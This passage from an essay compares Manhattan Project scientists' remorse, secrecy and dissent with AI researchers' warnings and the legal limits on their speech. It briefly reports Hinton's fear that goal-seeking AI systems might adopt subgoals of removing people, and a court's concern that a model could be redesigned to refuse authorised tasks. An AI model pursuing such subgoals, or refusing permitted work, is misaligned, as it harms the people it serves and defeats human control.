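The other remark comes from a 1947 lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World*, which the Bulletin reprinted (Oppenheimer, 1948). Oppenheimer described a "deep trouble and moral concern" that many physicists had felt, voiced and "tried to get over feeling". He thought radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, yet nobody agonised over radar. The bomb was different because its physics came straight from physicists' own laboratories and journals, and because they had suggested building it and pressed for it. Its use had also starkly shown the evil of modern war. He concluded that the physicists had, in "some sort of crude sense", known sin. Time reported this as a frank admission of science's sense of guilt.

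In a later passage that few people quote, Oppenheimer said he did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought such responsibility had been very ineffective in the past and was bound to remain so. In his view, it amounted to little more than telling a man of learning to be "properly uncomfortable". He believed a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity of science. This is an odd conclusion for a repentant man, since it leaves him nothing in particular to do.

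Mark Wolverton, who wrote a book about Oppenheimer's last years, calls the guilt-ridden scientist a myth in Broad Street Review's *Move over, Dr. Strangelove*. Oppenheimer objected to novels, plays and articles that showed him agonising over the bomb. Until he died, he maintained that building it and using it on two cities had been regrettable and tragic, but necessary and good. He sympathised with the campaign against nuclear tests but would not put his name to it. When the Kennedys invited him and Linus Pauling to a White House dinner in 1962, Oppenheimer arrived on time, while Pauling was late because he had been leading a protest outside the gates. Another writer, in Physics Today, says Oppenheimer was frequently proud of his role.

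Wolverton thinks the image of the guilt-stricken scientist lasts because people who do not understand science find it comforting to believe that scientists agonise over what they make. Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (2023) offers a similar explanation: the bomb's builders were eloquent about their mixed feelings, and so seemed to behave as the public would like upright scientists to. Kenneth Bainbridge, who ran the July test, told Oppenheimer afterwards that "now we are all sons of bitches", but neither man ever expressed explicit regret for his wartime work.

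These critics are right about Oppenheimer's stated opinion, but people can believe they acted rightly and still feel burdened by what they did. Oppenheimer left no diary, so both sides are largely guessing about what he felt.

### Remorse, pride and von Neumann's jibe

The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, who had helped persuade the United States to build the bomb, was clearer about his guilt. He later said of his wartime work, "I, too, am a war criminal". Szilard imagined himself on trial in a 1949 short story, "My Trial as a War Criminal". Lilli Hornig, who signed the petition at Los Alamos, remembered having "very mixed feelings".

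James Conant, the chemist who had helped to direct the programme, felt no such guilt. He disdained colleagues who "paraded their sense of guilt" and said that the moral conflict over Hiroshima hardly existed in his mind, though in old age he conceded that destroying Nagasaki had been a mistake. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist who worked on the plutonium reactors, told an interviewer, "I have no regrets." Edward Teller told the Academy of Achievement that his strongest feeling had been worry about what would happen when the bomb "is used in earnest". He thought Oppenheimer's language showed the conceit of scientists, who in his view only find what is already there. Teller's dread led him to promote the hydrogen bomb, whereas Urey, who described his own dread in the article "I'm a Frightened Man", was led to campaign for control of atomic weapons.

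The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the plutonium bomb, is supposed to have said, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Quotewise prints the line without a source, so its wording and occasion are uncertain, but it fits his known views. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *John von Neumann*, he once gave the physicist Richard Feynman the idea that a scientist need not be responsible for the whole world, and that social irresponsibility might be a reasonable stance. Contingent Magazine suggests that something similar annoyed Truman, who wanted both the credit for ending the war and any blame that came with it.

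The jibe is hard to test, because a person can feel real guilt and also enjoy being important enough to be guilty. Von Neumann and Teller had their own reasons for denying guilt, since they went on making weapons. But the jibe does show that a confession of this kind contains a boast, intended or not. An AI executive who says that a product could end the world is also saying that it is very powerful, and listeners may hear an advertisement.

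### What late testimony can prove

The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Veterans Reflect on the Bomb* collects interviews that show how widely people differed. Evelyne Litz remembered that on the day Germany surrendered, soldiers at Los Alamos raced around in jeeps and twenty people drank wine in her house, but on the day of Hiroshima none of her friends got together. Ben Bederson stressed the horror but also thought the bomb had saved lives. George Cowan said all the scientists he knew of had wanted a demonstration first.

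Cowan may remember his friends accurately, but his memory is a poor guide to the project, because 15 per cent of those polled in Chicago in July 1945 voted to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest. Libby remembered thinking that the war would go on and cost half a million American lives, but she may have been remembering a justification she heard later, since Truman gave the same figure in his 1955 memoirs. Her family was in real danger, though. One brother was a Marine on Okinawa, and her brother-in-law was to take the first minesweeper into a Japanese harbour.

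Late testimony is most reliable on concrete scenes like Litz's quiet evening, which she had little reason to invent. It can also prove that some people felt remorse and others did not. It cannot show how many felt each way, since the tapes include only people who lived long enough and agreed to talk, and it is weak evidence of what anyone felt in 1945. Even knowledgeable witnesses forget. When the author Priscilla McMillan told Voices of the Manhattan Project that she knew of no one who left Los Alamos before 1945 except Felix Bloch, who left very early, she overlooked Joseph Rotblat, whose departure is the most famous.

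Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when it was becoming clear that Germany would not have a bomb. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament. Bunk's *Inside the History of Nuclear Science* describes him as the only scientist to leave at that point and his later campaigning as a form of atonement. His departure matters more here than his campaigning, because it shows that a scientist could act on his conscience before the harm occurred.

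### Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Hinton is the AI researcher whom journalists most often compare to Oppenheimer. He invited the comparison himself. When people asked why he worked on something dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton* notes that Hinton had stopped saying this by the time he left Google in May 2023.

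In the newspaper interview that announced Hinton's departure, which The San Juan Daily Star reprinted, the reporter wrote that a part of him now regretted his life's work. That sentence made Hinton famous as a penitent, but the wording is the reporter's. Hinton himself said he took comfort in "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work if he had not (Fortune, 2023). He was plainly frightened at the time, and told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

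Geoffrey Hinton has since denied feeling guilt. On winning the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, though he was worried about the consequences, according to The Jordan Times. That December he said he had no "guilty regret", which he described as what people feel when they do something they know at the time they should not do. He only wished he had thought about safety earlier (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). A year later he gave an interviewer two reasons for not feeling guilty. He had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks, and without him progress "might have been delayed a week or two" (Sun, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, 2025). In 2023 he had called the second reason an excuse.

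Hinton's statements in 2026 are darker but still not confessions. They express dread and some regret, but by his own account he feels no guilt. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems pursuing a goal might arrive at subgoals that lead them to want to "get rid of people". By November he thought humanity might have been better off never developing AI, though he added that there was still time, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. That comes close to regretting the whole enterprise, but he has not despaired, and he keeps proposing remedies. He wants developers to prove that a new model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must, and thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He also joined 400 scientists who called for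 a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, changed his mind at about the same time. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop, and that "you could say I feel lost". In an essay that August on the psychology of researchers who face catastrophic risks, he described how hard it is to accept that one's own work might do great harm. He had come across the arguments years earlier but had not taken them seriously enough. This is closer to guilt than anything Hinton has said, because Bengio blames himself for not facing something he could have faced. But it is still mostly dread, and it made him change his work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems that are safe because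 they explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, came closest to despair. In April 2022 he announced that his institute had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and that since survival was unattainable, people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He proposed to measure dignity by how much an action improved the odds of survival, however small they were. He published the post on April Fool's Day and was deliberately evasive in it about whether it was a joke. He also told readers to keep working and warned them against desperate schemes.

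So even this text combines despair about the outcome with instructions to keep trying. Yudkowsky later moved further from resignation. In March 2023 he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes the catastrophe conditional on someone building the technology. He expresses little guilt, and has less cause for it than the others, since he did not build the models he fears.

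### Blame for a risk

Nobody can be guilty of a harm that has not occurred, but a person can be guilty of having created the risk of it. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong, and most legal systems will punish the driver for it. Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, whereas Stephen Perry had argued that it is not. The driver is to blame on either view, because risking other people's lives without justification is wrong even if nobody is worse off afterwards.

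Whether a gamble is unjustified depends on what the gambler knew or should have known, what good it might do, and whether the people at risk agreed to it. Hinton's first defence, which is about knowledge, is fair for the 1980s, when neural networks could barely recognise handwriting. A researcher who joins a frontier lab today believing that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone cannot use that defence. They have to argue that the benefits, or the alternatives, justify the danger, and the public has had little chance to agree to it.

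Hinton's second defence, that his absence would have made little difference, is open to an objection about joint action. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were answerable only for the difference they made, no crew member would have been answerable for the firestorm. Kutz concludes that people who knowingly take part in a joint project share responsibility for what it does, even when their contribution changes nothing.

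This argument is much stronger against some builders than others. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making, so they could not knowingly take part in bombing a city. In the 1980s, Hinton worked in a scattered academic field with no common plan to build anything dangerous. Employees of a company that openly aims to build superintelligence have joined such a plan. However, none of them intends the catastrophe, and sharing in recklessness is less culpable than sharing in an intended killing.

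### Two researchers, one disaster

The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" for the way our judgement of people depends on things they did not control. In an essay of that title (1976) he described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels, even one who saw everything. Other people will rightly tell the driver that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too easily.

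Agent-regret explains Oppenheimer better than either the myth or its debunking. He could consistently say that dropping the bomb was necessary and that physicists had known sin, if by "known sin" he meant bearing the burden of having done a terrible thing for reasons he thought sufficient. But agent-regret requires something that has actually happened, so the lorry driver cannot feel it about a child he might hit next week.

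Suppose two researchers, in two otherwise identical worlds, train the same AI model. They have the same evidence, and both think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model will lead to a million deaths. They go ahead out of the same mixture of curiosity, ambition and hope. A million people die in one world, and nothing goes wrong in the other.

If we judge only what the two could control, they are equally to blame, because they made the same choice for the same reasons. Yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. The second has a million deaths to answer for, and may owe the survivors amends that the first does not owe anyone. Thomas Nagel, who replied to Williams in the same year, thought that we can't give up the idea that people are to blame only for what they control, but also can't stop judging them by results. We don't need to resolve that conflict here, because neither researcher knows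 which world she is in on the day they start training. Any guilt she can reasonably feel that day is for the gamble, so it is the same for both, and a good outcome would not make the lucky one's choice a careful one.

AI researchers today are in the position of those two before the result. The physicists of late 1945 were in the same position regarding the nuclear war they feared, but not regarding Hiroshima, which had already been bombed.

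Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art, and argued that only later success could justify the choice. A gamble that risks human extinction could be judged this way only if it succeeded, because failure would leave nobody to judge it or feel remorse. Any guilt over extinction would therefore have to come before it happened.

### Stopping, or staying to help

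Oliphant's remorse could not bring anyone back, so he could only warn others and make what amends he could. Someone who feels guilty before the harm can still stop, which makes the guilt more useful but also more awkward. An AI researcher who professes dread and then trains a larger model invites a charge of hypocrisy that nobody could bring against a physicist who had left the bomb project.

Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, was astonished that the head of Anthropic, a company that builds AI, was warning about the end of humanity. Hinton was pleased that the company was giving such warnings. Both reactions make sense. Hypocrisy does not refute a warning, since a doctor who smokes may still be right about cigarettes. But it does weaken one reason for believing the warning, which is that the speaker seems convinced enough to act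 on it. Hinton's own warnings were more persuasive because he gave up his job to speak freely.

Researchers who continue often reply that staying reduces the risk. They argue that if careful people leave, careless ones will finish the work, whereas an insider can test models, find faults and argue for delay. This reply is serious because even a tiny effect on the risk matters. If one person's work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is about 8,000 lives, counting only people now alive. If it lowers the chance by the same amount, the expected gain is just as large. Whether it is right to stay therefore depends on whether the researcher's work raises or lowers the risk, which the researcher can hardly measure, and partly on who would take the job instead.

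The physicists' record is a reason to be suspicious of moral concern that comes before the harm. At Los Alamos they debated the morality of their work from the beginning. In a profile carried by Longreads (2023), Oppenheimer recalls their position that since atomic weapons could be made, they "must be realized for the world to see", as the best argument for better relations between nations. Someone who accepts this case for building the bomb to make the world safer has no point at which he should stop. Hans Bethe first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, then joined in the hope of proving it impossible, but the bomb worked.

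These cases show that the reply comes easily to anyone who wants to carry on, but not that it is false. Franck and Szilard could write informed warnings only because they were insiders, and somebody at an AI company has to do the safety research. The reply is more credible from a researcher who has said beforehand what would count as failure, such as the company ignoring a test result, and who leaves when it happens. Rotblat had such a condition. He had joined to make sure that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb, and he left when that reason was gone. Many of his colleagues who had joined for the same reason stayed.

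## Laws, contracts and money that shape who may speak

Joseph Rotblat was free to leave Los Alamos, but he recalled in a 1985 essay for the Bulletin that he had agreed to keep his reasons from his colleagues. They heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jacob Coxon announced his reasons for leaving Anthropic on X. The state did not completely silence the physicists, however, some of whom spoke to the press within weeks of Hiroshima, and AI companies have their own ways of keeping people quiet.

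### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

General Groves ran the project by compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker should know only what the job required. Oak Ridge's newspaper wrote on the day of the Nagasaki bombing that ordinary workers there had seen huge quantities of material go into the plants and nothing come out. The rule was meant to stop leaks, but it also limited dissent, because people who did not know they were making a bomb could hardly object to its use. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that the rule left few people at any site who knew enough to consider signing Szilard's petition.

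Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos be free to discuss their work with one another, while those in Chicago and Oak Ridge worked under tight controls. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis on the atomic scientists' movement, Drueding (2004) finds that the people who had lived under the strictest secrecy later fought hardest against extending it. Secrecy measures could also reveal information. When the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Szilard guessed that a test was near and decided it was time for his petition.

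Szilard did not think signing the petition was dangerous. In his covering letter of 4 July 1945, he reminded colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. Those Germans would have risked their lives, he wrote, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. On the same day, Groves wrote to ask Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell about a meeting Szilard had requested with him in 1943. If Szilard had mentioned anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*. Nothing came of the inquiry, but Szilard had clearly underestimated the risk.

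Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's Oak Ridge headquarters, preferred a gentler method. On 25 July he advised Groves to send the petition to the president, because this would make it easier to "control the individual activities" of politically minded scientists and keep them using official channels.

### What the physicists could say in autumn 1945

After Japan stopped fighting, Nichols wrote to Szilard that the limits on speech had not changed, that the Espionage Act still applied, and that "loose talk and speculation" by present or former workers endangered the nation. Scientists could repeat only what the government had already released. Most of that was in the Smyth report, a technical history issued three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, partly to show scientists what they could safely discuss.

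Szilard told the Army he intended to make the petition public. An officer then telephoned to say Groves wanted it classified as secret. Szilard asked for the reason in writing, since the petition contained no secrets, and received a three-page letter stamped "Secret". Its writer supposed that Groves did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project. By that account, the Army used a rule for protecting military information to hide a disagreement. Gest says the petition stayed classified until September 1958, but a stamp on Szilard's copy shows that the Atomic Energy Commission released it on 23 July 1957.

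According to Drueding, the scientists' new associations kept publicly quiet for two months at the War Department's request. Some individual scientists did speak publicly. The news report *Scientists Horrified* records that by 2 September Samuel Allison, speaking for seventeen bomb scientists, had told the press that they were horrified by the use made of their discovery. The law gave the Army far more power over data than over opinions like these. A physicist could tell an audience that there was no defence against the bomb, but not how many bombs the United States had.

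Groves also censored people who had never worked for him. That autumn nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show that the bomb could not be kept secret for long. They used prewar journals and the Smyth report to work out how it functioned, and wrote a textbook. One chapter described implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, when even the word was still taboo among officials. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, recounts that an official accused them of having seen secret reports, and that one of them replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary.

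The reviewers at Los Alamos advised the War Department not to comment, because any precise request for a cut would confirm the secret. Groves demanded the cut anyway. If the scientists refused, their publisher would receive a letter saying the War Department objected to the book. They gave in, though they had signed no secrecy agreement and had submitted the text voluntarily.

### The fight over the atomic energy bill

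The May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress on 3 October 1945, would have kept much of this secrecy in peacetime. A new commission could have declared almost any atomic information secret. According to Drueding, breaking its rules could have brought a $100,000 fine and ten years in prison, and passing on information with intent to endanger the country could have brought thirty years. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* puts the prison term for the lesser offence at five years.

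The bill divided senior scientists from junior ones. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who had all advised the government during the war, signed a telegram supporting it. Oppenheimer's support was half-hearted. According to Time's *International Terribly More Terrible*, he told Congress that such total control should not be the pattern for the future, and that gossip among scientists was "the lifeblood of physics". Herbert Anderson, a younger physicist, wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken. Arthur Compton disliked the bill's secrecy rules and did not sign the telegram, but he complained to his brother that "our scientific boys" had confused the issue by lobbying congressmen.

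The bill's sponsor in the House allowed only one day of hearings. After the scientists protested, he added another, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. Truman later withdrew his support for the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission, which the scientists wanted, but last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading secrets, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes.

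The Act also created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, unless the government had released it. Many people at the time thought the category included ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves, as the Pennsylvania group had done. The maximum penalty for violations was death. The scientists had won their fight with the military over who would run atomic energy, but the secrecy law they got was in some ways broader than the wartime rules.

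### The price of dissent

The government more often punished outspoken scientists by withdrawing or refusing a security clearance, which physicists needed for secret work, than by imprisoning them. It could do this without proving a crime. Few went to prison for what they said, and none for giving a speech about international control. Many of the petition's signers could not get clearances after the war. From 1947 scientists who had been active in the movement had growing trouble with their clearances, and Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee, spent years under suspicion of associating with spies. The movement's leaders also began to police it, sending memos that told members to separate scientific facts from political opinions.

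Oppenheimer's case is the most famous. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Nichols, who had become the commission's general manager, sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, and a false story he had told wartime security officers about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union. Another charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard evidence for about four weeks in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission then ruled against him by four votes to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth report, cast the only dissenting vote.

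The commission's majority said it was judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his advice about the hydrogen bomb. Many physicists did not believe this, and in 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed. The case is a poor example of punishment for public dissent, though it is often used as one, because Oppenheimer had given his advice on the bomb in secret, as an official adviser. He lost his access to government but kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The hearing mainly showed scientists that advice given inside government could be held against them years later.

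### Contracts at the AI companies

An AI company usually controls what employees say through their employment contracts and their own money. It cannot imprison a critic, though stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States.

Confidentiality agreements bar staff from disclosing what they learn at work, such as training methods and unreleased models. A non-disparagement agreement with an AI company bars criticism of the company, including true criticism based on public information. In this respect it is stricter than the Atomic Energy Act, which left physicists free to criticize the Atomic Energy Commission as long as they revealed no restricted data.

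Companies have also copied compartmentalisation. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had cut the number of people with access to its new algorithms, partly because it feared foreign spies. Staff on one secret project had to check that a colleague was inside the same "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. Such rules, like those at Oak Ridge, may also limit how many employees know enough to object.

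Frontier labs pay researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or similar units that become theirs over several years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Staff who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign, although the equity was worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

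A threat of this kind can silence people without being carried out. Nobody outside the company can know how many people it silenced, because they had also promised not to mention the agreement.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom withheld their names, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what they feared was legal.

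### What whistleblower law now covers

Legislators have since met some of these demands. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. In August 2026 the European Union extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act. At the federal level, the United States has only bills. The main one is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties.

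| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Act | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public |
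| US federal bill | Employees and contractors, present and former | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor |

The Californian law also stops companies from using contracts to block the reports it protects. But it sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its special protection doesn't cover researchers who train models but have no safety duties. They would have to rely on California's older law for employees who report illegal acts.

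These laws give little protection to a person who wants to tell the public that the whole enterprise is too dangerous. California protects reports to officials, so it would not cover a post like Coxon's. The EU allows people to go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but only to report a breach of the law. Saying that superintelligence may kill everyone does not meet that condition.

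Researchers can, however, say they believe AI is dangerous without revealing anything confidential. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, could put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent while still employed there, but he might have been in legal trouble if he had published internal test results to support the figure. Contracts therefore allow the public to hear a great deal about how worried researchers are, but less about what they have seen. The physicists could not freely share their data either, but their listeners had already seen photographs of Hiroshima.

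### Who profits from a warning

The physicists owned no shares in the bomb, but they did have interests of their own. They wanted to publish and to work in laboratories without armed guards, and civilian control promised them more freedom to do both. Some became famous. Nakazawa (2023), in *A Japanese scholar gives her personal view on J. Robert Oppenheimer*, counts more than 35 organisations in which Oppenheimer was a leader after the war, and more than 120 broadcasts and lectures that he agreed to give.

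Physicists also received money, much of it from the armed forces. The physicist Philip Morrison warned that a scientist who needed large machines and was offered a Navy contract "would be more than human to refuse", according to a history published by LASG, a campaign group in New Mexico. The contracts brought secrecy into the universities. So some physicists did profit from fear of the bomb, though those who worked for the military profited more than those who campaigned for international control.

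The leaders of AI companies have far more at stake. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Scott Galloway (2026) finds it "obnoxious and unhelpful" that founders are voicing concern only after becoming billionaires. He asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He mainly objects that a few people collect the gains while everyone else bears the risk.

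The usual reply is that many of those who warn give up money to do it. This is a good answer for people like Kokotajlo, who refused to sign before he knew that OpenAI would back down. Hinton left a senior job at Google. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, so he had little time to earn equity and gave up the chance to earn more. None of them had an obvious commercial reason to make AI sound powerful. But the reply does not apply to the founders, who issue similar warnings and keep their shares.

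In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball challenges the assumption that the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world. He thinks the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and has done it so well that it now believes the myth itself. On this view, Coxon can be completely sincere and still be repeating his employers' story, so no sacrifice can answer Ball's objection.

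Ball is right that sincerity is not evidence. Giving up a fortune shows that someone believes a claim, and may show that they have seen something alarming, but it can't show that the claim is true. Ball's argument doesn't show that the claim is false either. People in an industry can tell a self-serving story about its importance and also be building something dangerous, just as the physicists were quite vain about their place in history and also right about the arms race.

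### Warnings as evidence in court

Even if AI companies' warnings serve as advertising, they can also be used against the companies in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the suit cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

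People who sue over a dangerous product often have to search a company's private files for proof that its managers knew of the danger, but here the managers had acknowledged it in interviews. The suit may well fail, since a court may doubt that a law on business practices lets it halt a whole field of research. But even a failed suit gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives and staff to say less. People who think the warnings are hype might welcome this, but anyone who finds them informative should worry, because punishing candour could leave the public knowing less.

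### Who decides how the technology is used

The physicists had no say over the use of what they built. Scientists led the early research on fission, but Nakazawa writes that they became cogs in a wheel once the War Department took over building the bomb. The government was free to ignore the Franck committee's recommendation of a demonstration. An AI company, by contrast, keeps control of the model it sells access to and can write limits on its use into the contract.

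In its dealings with the American military, Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal from military systems within 180 days.

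Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the resulting designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority rejected the charge of retaliation and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani,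 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to one, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Erik Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, defends the government's side with a thought experiment. In 1945, a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb, and Truman wants to buy two. The company's head, Oppenheimer, will sell only bombs with a switch that disarms them over populated areas, though he is willing to stage a public demonstration. The company keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg thinks that we are in this situation now if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, and that anyone who objects to government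 control must explain why someone else deserves the power.

Torenberg works for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in rivals of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome. His question is still fair, because nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can switch off a weapon has a kind of power that democracies normally reserve for governments.

But McBombalds has the only bomb, whereas the Pentagon can buy AI from other companies, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the country of the technology. The story also overlooks that McBombalds's offer of a demonstration is close to what the Franck committee had asked for. Readers who think the committee was right in 1945 may wish somebody had been able to insist on a demonstration. Torenberg's example makes a stronger case that private control of a superweapon would be alarming than that the government would use it well.

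For people who want to warn, the dispute shows that a company can refuse to allow a use it has doubts about, which no group of physicists could do in 1945, and can sue the government if it retaliates. But refusing may cost the company billions, and a smaller one might not survive.

### The state moves closer

During 2026 the American government took more control over AI models, which narrowed the contrast with the Manhattan Project. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many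 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The government has not taken over the companies, which still own their models, hire whom they like and compete with one another. Although the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, it showed that officials can take a commercial model off the market at short notice. A company that depends on officials' goodwill may hesitate to criticise them.

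Export controls could also limit what individual researchers say. American rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, so if officials applied the rule to the methods behind the strongest models, colleagues might need permission to discuss those methods with each other. Information that a company has published is normally exempt, so these controls are much narrower than the "restricted data" of 1946.

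According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), the administration was refusing in early November to disclose how the framework operates. In 1945 the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists objected to the May-Johnson bill partly because the commission it proposed could use its security rules to hide the decisions that critics would want to examine. An AI researcher today can lawfully take a warning to federal officials, but may be unable to find out how they test the model or whether they act on the results.

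## Head counts and what one refusal can change

Scientists whose warnings are ignored can still refuse to do the work. Many people think refusing was a stronger threat in the 1940s than it is now, because few could build a bomb and many can build AI. Klyman and Piliero describe AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries, which makes it far harder to contain. But the claim that the bomb had few builders mixes up three vastly different numbers: how many people the project employed, how many people understood its purpose, and how many organisations could have finished a bomb.

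### The builders of the bomb

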